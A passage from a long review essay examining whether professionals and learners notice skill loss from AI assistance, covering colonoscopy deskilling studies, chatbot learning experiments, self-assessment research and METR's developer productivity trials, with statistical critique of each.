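| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
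| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI than before. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate at the start, so Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill.

The result for the less experienced group is hard to interpret. These doctors were still learning, and their procedures in the last phase came, on average, about 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase (14, 17 and 25).

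The six experienced doctors are the better comparison with the Polish study. They did more than 1,000 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and more than 1,000 after it was removed. Ignoring differences between doctors, samples of that size would have given a nearly 90% chance of detecting a 6-point fall in their rate, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 3-point fall.

### Can both results be right?

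The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Looked back at existing records | Planned in advance, phases in a fixed order |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
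| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while still using it on others | After the AI had gone |
| Change among experienced doctors | −6.0 points | −1.1 points |

Pedersen and colleagues put most weight on the timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. That would also fit the idea that the Polish doctors had changed their habits. But it offers little reassurance to a hospital that plans to keep its AI, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the system was off.

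The choice of measure could also matter. AI mainly helps doctors find very small adenomas, so those may be the ones they stop looking for. A doctor who began to overlook 3-millimetre adenomas would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one.

The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Perhaps they paid little attention to it and kept searching as before, in which case they had no reason to lose any skill. Some found its sound signal disturbing. They each did about 180 AI-assisted colonoscopies, while the Polish study recorded fewer than 40 per doctor, which seems a small number to weaken a skill built up over 28 years.

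The results also conflict less than they appear to. Both studies report the change as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change and a lower number means a decline. The 95% confidence interval was 0.53 to 0.89 in Poland and 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced doctors in Norway. Both intervals include a true value of 0.8, which corresponds to a fall of about 4 points.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study of clinicians' skill after exposure to AI, the Polish study. The review appeared in October 2026 but does not include the Norwegian trial, published that June. It classes the Polish finding as a "signal", its label for results that rest on a single study or a design open to other explanations. Pedersen and colleagues cite a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall over three years. That study has the same weakness as Pedersen and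 colleagues' own results for less experienced doctors, since people may improve over three years for other reasons.

### Errors that give no signal

If the Polish doctors did get worse, they would have needed some sign that they were missing more adenomas to notice it. But a missed adenoma, like the radiologist's missed tumour, looks normal to the doctor who missed it.

Her other mistakes are easier to detect. If she can't get the camera to the far end of the bowel, she knows straight away. If she removes a harmless piece of tissue, she learns this from the laboratory report, but she gets almost no feedback on what she leaves behind.

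Some missed growths are later found as cancers, but too rarely and too late to teach a doctor much. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy: A Tool, Not a Necessity for Experts* reports that endoscopists miss up to 25% of growths, and that cancers appear between examinations at a rate of 0.5 to 1 per 1,000 patients per year. A doctor who examines 300 patients and follows them all for three years can expect at most one such cancer. If her skill declined and the risk rose by a quarter, she could not tell. She might also never hear about a cancer if the patient went to another hospital.

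When the AI is on, it could give the doctor some feedback by drawing a box around a polyp she hasn't seen yet. But she doesn't know whether she would have spotted it a second later without the box, and Koriat and Bjork's experiments with word pairs suggest that she may be too ready to think she would have.

### Why counting doesn't help one doctor

A doctor could keep a tally of her own results. In the Polish study, the average doctor did 42 colonoscopies without AI in the first period and 34 in the second. At the average detection rates, she would have found adenomas in about 12 of the 42 patients and 8 of the 34. If her skill had not changed, she would have found them in about 10 of the 34, a difference of about two patients in three months.

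Chance alone easily produces a difference of that size. The *standard error* measures how much the difference between her two rates would typically vary by luck:

standard error = √(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 42 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 34) ≈ 0.10

A doctor's recorded rate typically changes by about 10 percentage points through chance alone, which is more than the 6-point decline. About one in four doctors whose true rate had fallen by 6 points would see their recorded rate rise. A similar proportion of doctors who had not changed at all would see a fall of 6 points or more. A doctor's own figures would therefore not justify either concluding that she was fine or panicking.

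To detect the decline reliably, she would need far more procedures. The standard formula for the number required in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 6 points. One doctor would therefore need about as many colonoscopies from before the AI arrived as all 19 Polish doctors had together. At one American health system, described below, the median gastroenterologist did 307 screening colonoscopies in a year. At that pace, she would need more than two and a half years of records from before the AI and the same amount from working without it afterwards, and by then her patients and equipment would probably have changed. A hospital can get an answer sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but it can't tell from the pooled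 results whether any one doctor has got worse.

In the Norwegian trial, for example, one experienced doctor found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 36.1% of 216 patients before using AI and in 28.5% of 260 patients after its removal. That fall is larger than the Polish average and was measured over several times as many procedures, but it isn't statistically significant. Another experienced doctor's rate nearly doubled, from 14.3% to 27.7%, and that change isn't significant either.

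### What endoscopists believe about their detection rates

In several studies, endoscopists have assessed their own performance, and one of these studies used the same measure and register as the Norwegian trial. Moritz, Holme and colleagues (2016), in *An explorative study from the Norwegian Quality Register Gastronet*, asked 39 doctors who had just joined Gastronet to estimate their results before receiving any feedback. On average, the doctors thought they found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 16.3% of patients. The rate in the register was 20.8%, so they underestimated their performance by about 4.5 percentage points, though this difference could be due to chance.

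Individual estimates were much less accurate than the average suggests. They ranged from 5% to 70% and barely agreed with the register, scoring 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Chance variation in the recorded rates explains only part of the mismatch. Half of the doctors had 59 or fewer procedures on record, and with 59, a recorded rate can easily be 5 percentage points off by chance. More experienced doctors were no better at estimating their rates. Only 39% of the doctors invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in their own performance.

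Silent errors can't be the only reason for these poor estimates. The doctors also underestimated how often they reached the far end of the bowel, even though they could see each time whether they had. They estimated 88.8%, but the rate in the register was 93.1%. Turning dozens of separate memories into an accurate percentage is evidently hard.

An American study had more favourable results. In *Perception of Personal and Health System Adenoma Detection Rates are Variable*, De Silva, Kaneshiro and colleagues surveyed 41 gastroenterologists at a large academic health system in Los Angeles. On average, the doctors estimated their own adenoma detection rates at 36.0%, and the true average was 35.7%. The group had almost no overall bias, but individual doctors' estimates could still have been far too high or far too low. On average, the doctors underestimated their rate for male patients by about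 5 percentage points.

Some of the American doctors may have remembered their detection rate from a report. In a survey by Peng and Rex, *Surveying ADR knowledge and practices among US gastroenterologists*, 80% of gastroenterologists said they tracked their detection rate, although many misunderstood what it included. Feedback was less common in an earlier survey by Gellad, Voils and colleagues (2014), *Physician Perceptions on Colonoscopy Quality*, where 38.8% received reports on the quality of their colonoscopies. A doctor who knows her rate from a report can be right about it without having any sense of how well she is searching. If the report combines days with and without AI, she will also get a misleading idea of how well she works alone.

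*Impact of experience on self-assessment accuracy of clinical colonoscopy competence* found that novices tended to overrate their competence, while experienced endoscopists tended to underrate theirs and were more accurate overall.

All of these studies concern present performance, and none includes a question to doctors about whether they had got worse. The Polish study and the Norwegian trial both measured detection, but neither reports that doctors were asked to estimate their detection rates or to say whether they thought the rates had changed. The nearest thing to evidence of awareness is that the results surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who helped to run the Polish study and works at one of its four centres (Fortune, 2025). If doctors at his centre had been complaining that they were missing more polyps, he would probably have expected a decline, but one researcher's surprise is weak evidence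 of what the 19 doctors had noticed.

The researchers could easily have asked the doctors how much they thought their detection rates had changed. The 42 procedures per doctor before AI was introduced and 34 after were too few to check any one doctor's answer, but the researchers could have compared the doctors' average estimate with the measured 6-point fall.

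## Students and programmers who learn with a chatbot

Education researchers have asked people to judge their own performance more often than the colonoscopy researchers did. But most of their participants were still learning a skill, so any harm from AI meant they learned less than they would have without it. Learners cannot detect this by comparing their current ability with their past ability, because they may well have improved. They have to estimate how good they would be if they had studied without AI.

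### Maths pupils in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

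The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same AI model but had the solutions, a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
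|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

(The scores for the two chatbots are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.)

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores.

Pupils who used GPT Base mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer. When the researchers did the same, GPT Base was right only 51% of the time. Yet when it tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, pupils did no worse than usual on the matching exam problem. The wrong methods should have misled them if they had studied its solutions, so Bastani and colleagues concluded that the pupils were copying answers without taking them in.

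### What the pupils thought of their exams

An earlier version of the paper, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the five questions that pupils answered after each exam. Two of them concern the pupils' judgment of themselves:

- "How much do you think you learned from this whole class session?" The five options ran from "A great deal" to "Nothing at all".
- "How well do you think you performed in this quiz?" The five options ran from "Excellent" to "Very Poorly", with "Average" in the middle.

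The other three questions were about how long the exam had taken, how useful the practice had been, and how many minutes of exam time pupils would give up for the AI's help.

The table shows how the chatbot groups' answers differed from the textbook group's. For the two ratings, the unit is roughly one standard deviation of the pupils' underlying opinions, and the ± figures are 95% margins of error.

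| | How much they learned | How well they did | Minutes they would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | −0.08 ± 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.15 | +2.2 ± 1.4 |
| GPT Tutor | +0.07 ± 0.11 | +0.13 ± 0.11 | +3.7 ± 1.1 |

Pupils who used GPT Base did worse in the exam than the textbook group but rated their performance and learning about as highly. Pupils who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the textbook group, although they had not.

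The Hechinger Report, an education news site, reported that students did not think ChatGPT had caused them to learn less, but none of the researchers' five questions were about that. The researchers compared average ratings between groups, which does not show how any individual student thought ChatGPT had affected her.

The ratings may also have been too imprecise to reveal whether pupils noticed the harm. Pupils with better grades in the previous year scored higher in the exam and rated their performance higher. The size of these two relationships suggests how much a pupil's rating normally changes with her score. If pupils had noticed the harm from GPT Base as well as they notice ordinary differences in ability, their ratings should have changed by about:

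−0.054 × (2.517 ÷ 1.334) ≈ −0.10

Here 0.054 is the loss in exam score as a fraction of full marks, and the other two numbers are the effects of previous grades on the rating and on the score. The measured change was −0.02, with a margin of error from −0.17 to +0.13. That range includes both −0.10 and zero, so pupils may have been as aware of this loss as of any other difference in their results, or not aware of it at all.

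The word "Average" is also a problem because everyone in a class had the same kind of help. If they had all done worse, a pupil who compared herself with her classmates would have had no reason to lower her rating.

The GPT Tutor result is firmer evidence of misjudgment. Those pupils scored practically the same on the exam as the textbook group, yet their ratings were higher by more than the margin of error. They may have felt well prepared because their practice had gone well.

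### Predicting a score without the chatbot

Maier and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether learners can judge their unaided performance. Their participants practised on ten fraction problems, predicted how many of six new problems they would solve, and then attempted them without AI. After each answer, they rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

One group practised without AI, and four practised with the chatbot. Of those four, one received feedback on how it used the chatbot, one earned fewer points if it asked for more help, and one had both.

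| Type of practice | Predicted score | Actual score | Underestimate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Chatbot only | 3.2 | 3.7 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Chatbot and feedback | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Chatbot and points | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot, feedback and points | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

All five groups underestimated themselves on average, by about 9 percentage points in the group with only the chatbot and 16 in the group without AI. Neither the underestimates nor the AUCs differed significantly across the groups.

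All four chatbot groups in the table underestimated themselves by less than the group without AI, which is a hint that AI made people less modest. A simple test comparing only the first two rows gives a difference of 0.40 problems, which would just count as statistically significant. But there are ten possible pairs of groups, and with that many comparisons, one can easily look significant by chance. Even if the difference is real, the people who used the chatbot made more accurate predictions.

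Individual errors also varied widely around the averages, with a standard deviation of 1.6 problems in the chatbot-only group. If those errors followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the group overestimated their score by at least one problem. The AUCs are even less informative about individuals, since each comes from only six answers. Maier and colleagues also had to leave out nearly half of the participants because they had got all six right or all six wrong.

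These participants had unusually good information for making their predictions. Unlike many people who use AI at work, they knew from the start that they would be tested without it, and they saw the correct solution after every practice problem, so they could check how they had done on any problem they had tried themselves.

The chatbot-only group also had little loss of skill to notice. They solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for the group without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of the chatbot-only group ever asked for a complete answer. The experiment shows that people can practise with a chatbot without becoming overconfident, but it cannot show whether they would notice a loss of skill.

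Participants who asked for more answers did worse on the test. The odds of solving a test problem were 32% lower for every additional 10 percentage points of practice problems on which a participant requested the full answer. These participants may have practised less as a result of their requests, or they may have been weaker at fractions to begin with. Before practising, participants also rated their confidence that they could do fractions without AI, and the less confident ones asked for more answers and scored lower. Participants seem to have had some idea of their ability before they started, but the group averages do not show whether the heaviest users foresaw their low scores.

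### Feedback on how people use AI

Participants in this experiment received *metacognitive feedback*, which is information that helps people judge and manage their own thinking. After each practice problem, they saw a short AI-written note about how they had used the chatbot, what this meant for their practice, and something to notice about how they worked. A bar showed who had done the work, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The notes did not include whether an answer was right or any advice to use the chatbot less.

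Chatbot users who received the notes asked for the full answer on about 5 percentage points fewer problems than those who didn't, and scored about 5 points higher on the test. The notes seem to have helped mainly by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one full answer, people without notes asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with notes.

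The evidence for the higher scores is thin. Maier and colleagues had predicted an improvement and used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. The ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to almost 11 points. The group with notes scored about the same as the people who practised without AI, so at best the notes prevented a loss that the chatbot might otherwise have caused.

People's judgments of themselves did not detectably improve. Their predictions were about as far off as those of the chatbot-only group, and their confidence was no better a guide to which answers were right. They may have changed how they practised simply because the notes reminded them how much of the work the chatbot was doing. They could act on that information without sensing any change in their skill, just as a pilot who counts her hand-flown approaches can decide to fly more of them without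 feeling rusty.

The point system was less successful. A correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had asked the chatbot for no more than guidance, 5 if she had asked for a partial result, and 1 if she had asked for the full answer. The system reduced chatbot use overall but did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. The points were worth no money, so a real incentive might work better.

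### Experiments that found a clearer loss

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also used fraction problems, but their chatbot gave answers more readily. It already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers removed the chatbot without warning before the last three problems. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, and the last one used reading comprehension instead of fractions.

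| | Participants analysed | Score after practice with AI | Score after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants could solve three with the chatbot's help. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a pretest without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

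In the second experiment, 61% of the people given a chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers. These people scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the pretest, while people who had practised without AI scored 1 point higher and people who had asked the chatbot for hints scored 5 points higher. As in Maier and colleagues' experiment, people chose how to use the chatbot, so getting answers from it may not have caused the whole decline.

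Participants could describe their own AI use fairly accurately. Of the 37 who said they had not used the chatbot, 84% had sent it no messages. But the researchers did not ask participants whether they thought their skill had changed. Because the same people took a pretest and a final test, the researchers could have measured awareness of change by adding one question about how the two results compared.

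People who had used AI skipped more of the final problems in the first experiment (20% compared with 11%) and the third (8% compared with 1%). The difference in the second was small and not statistically significant. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a lack of persistence. Some participants may instead have realised they could no longer solve the problems, which would be a form of awareness. Others may have been annoyed that the chatbot had gone. Pay did not depend on the score, so the lower scores may also partly reflect less effort.

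Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never struggle with a problem alone do not find out what they are capable of. If so, AI could harm self-knowledge as well as skill, but they leave this for future research.

Programmers can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, a package of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it. On average, they were not significantly faster. People who handed all the coding to the assistant saved some time but learned less about the library. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of working with the assistant, and in three of them people kept thinking about the problem and learned well.

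Programmers who are no faster with AI have less reason to mistake its speed for their own competence, and some programmers suspect that they are learning less. Most participants in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One said it sometimes felt as if "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well". The study did not compare what participants said with test results, so we cannot tell whether those who worried most had learned least.

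### Chatbots that leave people feeling well informed

Some chatbot designs may mislead learners more than others do. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 participants to use one of four chatbots to understand an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. One was a standard chatbot. The other three were modes of Deep3, a system the researchers had designed to make students think harder.

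Users of the standard chatbot felt that they understood the material well but learned the least. Those who received guided hints learned the most. Users of a mode called "future-self explanations" judged their own understanding most accurately, but the mode demanded more mental effort. The researchers based their designs partly on interviews with students, one of whom wanted to talk to a version of "myself that knows a lot more".

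This pattern fits the illusions of competence that Koriat and Bjork found with word pairs, since a standard chatbot shows the learner a finished answer. But each chatbot had only about 21 users, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. Hints also do not always make people judge themselves accurately, since the Turkish pupils who got hints from GPT Tutor still overrated their exam performance.

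Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI can help people learn and that its users can judge the benefit quite well. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the groups could use any AI tools. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second.

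At the end, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them if they had been allowed to use it. This question comes closer than the earlier ones to asking learners what AI did to their skill. Students who had been allowed to use AI gave estimates close to the measured effect, while the others overestimated the benefit.

The result is encouraging, but AI had in fact helped, which is what both groups expected. Someone who always believes that AI helps would also have been right. To find out whether people can detect harm, researchers would need to compare the estimates of learners whom AI had helped with those of learners whom it had harmed. Contractor and Reyes's study included a few students who had AI write for them, and the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than those of students who had never had it. But these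 students were only 9% of the AI users, fewer than ten people.

General satisfaction is an even weaker guide. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), 16 times as many students said AI learning aids had improved their education as said the aids had made it worse, and the aids did improve learning. But the Turkish pupils with GPT Tutor also found their practice more useful than the textbook group did, and they did no better in the exam.

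### Learners who knew and carried on

Psychologists distinguish noticing a problem (monitoring) from acting on it (control). A learner can notice that she relies too much on AI and still fail to stop.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess students. The researchers included Hamsa and Osbert Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish experiment. Every student received tips from an AI at key moments in training games. The only difference between the groups was that some students could also press a button for help whenever they wanted.

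Students with the button improved by 30% over the programme, compared with 64% for those without it. The students with the button knew they were relying on it too much, according to the article, yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. In a survey after the programme, many said that pressing the button made them feel they had accomplished less and made training less rewarding. The students with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, which probably explains part of the difference in improvement.

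Asking for help did the most damage when a position was difficult but within the student's ability, and made little difference when it was very easy or very hard. Students who had spent more time on chess before the programme lost less from having the help button, but stronger players lost no less than beginners.

The students took the survey after the 12-week programme ended, so it does not show whether they recognised during the programme that they were pressing the button too often. They may also have known that they asked for too much help without knowing how much it had held back their learning. Their chess had improved, and they would have needed to see the other group's results to discover that they might have improved twice as much.

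Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that people who recognise a problem will correct it. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) offers similar evidence from surveys of physics students before and after a lesson about chatbots. The share who agreed that using chatbots can create false confidence rose from 58% to 88%, but the share who agreed that deadlines were a reason to use them also rose, from 65% to 88%. Different students answered the two surveys, so the lesson may not have caused either change, but evidently many students can hold both views at once.

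Maier and colleagues' participants used the chatbot less when the notes showed them how they were using it. But they saw a note right after each problem, and the practice session had only ten problems. The chess students had to resist pressing the button for 12 weeks, and no one has tested whether such notes would still influence people after that long.

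## Judging work done together with an AI

The chess students were judging months of training. When people use AI at work, they more often have to judge a task they have just finished, both how well it went and how much the AI helped. Several experiments have compared such judgments with actual scores and times.

### Logic problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment with law school admission problems mentioned at the start in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, the final version of which appeared in the 2026 volume of *Computers in Human Behavior*. In the first of two studies, 246 participants solved 20 problems with a ChatGPT window open beside each one and had to send at least one prompt per problem. The researchers compared them with 3,543 people from an earlier study who had solved the same problems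 unaided and averaged 9.5 out of 20.

In the second study, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone.

| | Average score (out of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People overestimated their scores by nearly 4 points whether they used ChatGPT or worked alone. In the second study, ChatGPT raised both scores and estimates by about 3.5 points, so it did not make people more overconfident. It also did not affect how well they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without.

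The ChatGPT users may have overestimated their scores mainly because they overestimated ChatGPT. Someone who copies answers from a system she believes to be almost perfect will expect a high score. In the first study, the users thought ChatGPT would have solved nearly 18 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs, slightly more than they scored with its help.

Participants in the second study expected a bonus if their estimate came close to their real score, but they still overestimated about as much as those in the first. The bonus was only 50 pence, however, for a task that took the ChatGPT users 52 minutes on average.

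People who said they understood the technology better overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so self-rated understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in people's errors. Because participants rated their own AI literacy, those who overrated it may also have overrated their test scores. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, therefore puts it too strongly in Aalto University's press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* when saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

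### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves the most, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. They argued that people need the same skills to recognise good work as to produce it. If so, a radiologist whose skills declined would also get worse at judging her own readings. But Kruger and Dunning compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone whose skill was declining.

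Critics object that statistical effects alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose three equally skilled people would each average 10 out of 20 on a test, but all expect to score 13. On the day, one is unlucky, one gets her usual score and one is lucky.

| | Score | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| Usual score | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Lucky | 13 | 13 | 0 |

All three judged their ability equally well, but the lowest scorer seems to know herself worst. This is regression to the mean, which may also have exaggerated the fall in detection rates at the best Polish colonoscopy centres. People with extreme scores have usually had some good or bad luck, which their estimates do not reflect. Optimism then raises everyone's estimates, so errors look larger among low scorers than among high scorers.

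To allow for this, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates a person's underlying skill from her score on the day:

chance of a right answer = Φ(θ)

chance she thinks she has = Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)

Here θ is her skill, and Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The bias b moves everyone's estimates up or down. A σ above 1 pulls estimates towards the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves and strong performers may underestimate themselves. Results therefore count as a Dunning-Kruger effect in this model only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

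In the first study, the researchers estimated b at 0.23 and σ at 1.78 for the earlier sample without AI, and b at 0.45 and σ at 1.01 for the ChatGPT users. These values give the following estimates for a weak performer (θ = −0.5) and a strong one (θ = 1):

| | Expected score | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak performer | 6.2 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Strong performer | 16.8 | 15.1 | 18.5 |

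Without AI, weak performers overestimate themselves and strong performers underestimate themselves, but with ChatGPT both overestimate themselves. The second study's result was similar but less clear, with a σ of 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. It did not replicate the finding that ChatGPT users had the larger bias.

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears when people use AI. But ChatGPT had made everyone's scores more alike, and much of the "skill" in their statistical model was ChatGPT's, so the result does not show that weak performers became better at judging themselves. The raw scores also still show the Dunning-Kruger pattern, with the 110 lowest scorers in the first study overestimating themselves by 4.5 points and the 22 highest by 1.7. The researchers suggest that AI may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware of their performance".

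### Recognising the AI's influence

To judge her own contribution, a person also has to know which of her conclusions came from the AI. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) tested this with 342 undergraduates at a Chinese university. They worked on 24 problems in reasoning, reading data and judging whether claims were credible, giving a first answer and then a final one to each. A third of the students worked alone. Another third consulted ChatGPT between the two answers, and the rest also consulted it but had to answer three questions before finalising, such as "What is my own reason for the answer before relying on AI?"

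| | Alone | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Final confidence (0–100) | 68 | 76 | 72 |
| Accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers | – | 62% | 40% |

After each problem, students who had used ChatGPT rated how much it had influenced them. Ren compared these ratings with how often their final answers matched ChatGPT's. The correlation was weak (0.24) for students who only used ChatGPT and stronger (0.51) for those who also answered the questions. The first group also reported less influence than the second, relative to how often their final answers matched ChatGPT's.

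However, agreement is a poor measure of influence, because a student may have chosen the same answer before asking ChatGPT. Ren's index of underestimation also compares each student with the average student, so it can show that one group underestimated ChatGPT's influence more than another, but not that students in general underestimate it.

Some of the published figures also contradict one another. Ren reports that students who simply used ChatGPT gave the same final answer as ChatGPT 59% of the time. ChatGPT was wrong on 34% of their problems and they accepted 62% of those wrong answers, so wrong answers account for 21 of the 59 percentage points and right answers for the other 38. Even if the students were right every time they rejected a wrong answer, they could have got at most about 51% of the problems right, yet Ren reports 72%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or measure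 something other than what the paper describes.

If the basic result holds, the three questions helped students reject bad advice and added only about 18 seconds per problem. Students who answered them were also less likely to take credit for right answers and blame ChatGPT or the problem for wrong ones. A professional who explains her results in that self-serving way would have little reason to suspect that her skill was slipping.

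### Programmers who felt faster

People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test, run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose the tasks for which the programmers could use AI. The AI tools dated from February to June 2025 and were mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

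For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers' beliefs and results were equivalent to:

- **Forecast before the work:** 76 minutes with AI
- **Estimate after the study:** 80 minutes
- **Measured time:** 119 minutes

The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. Outside experts in economics had predicted a time saving of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what the programmers believed.

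Although the programmers had recorded the times themselves, it was hard for them to notice that the AI was not saving them time, because no one did the same task twice. To see the slowdown, a programmer would have had to average over many tasks of varying difficulty, much as an endoscopist would need hundreds of patients to see a change in her detection rate.

The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and should not be quoted as a finding about current ones. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. The true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted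 to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One said that working the old way was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. The programmers may have had some idea of which tasks AI would help with, even if they were wrong about how much.

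The later experiment changes the answer to whether AI saves programmers time, but it does not show whether they have become better at judging how much time it saves. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April 2026, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two estimates can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project hardly needs.

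Nobody measured the respondents' actual speed, so their answers can't be checked directly, but METR has reasons to suspect exaggeration. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains than any other group. The researchers also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could see finished work from two of the seven, and were confident that both had overstated the gain.

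Large gains have become more plausible since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. This estimate covers the company's overall progress, so an individual engineer there could still be wrong about how much time AI saves her.

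### Time savings on simple tasks

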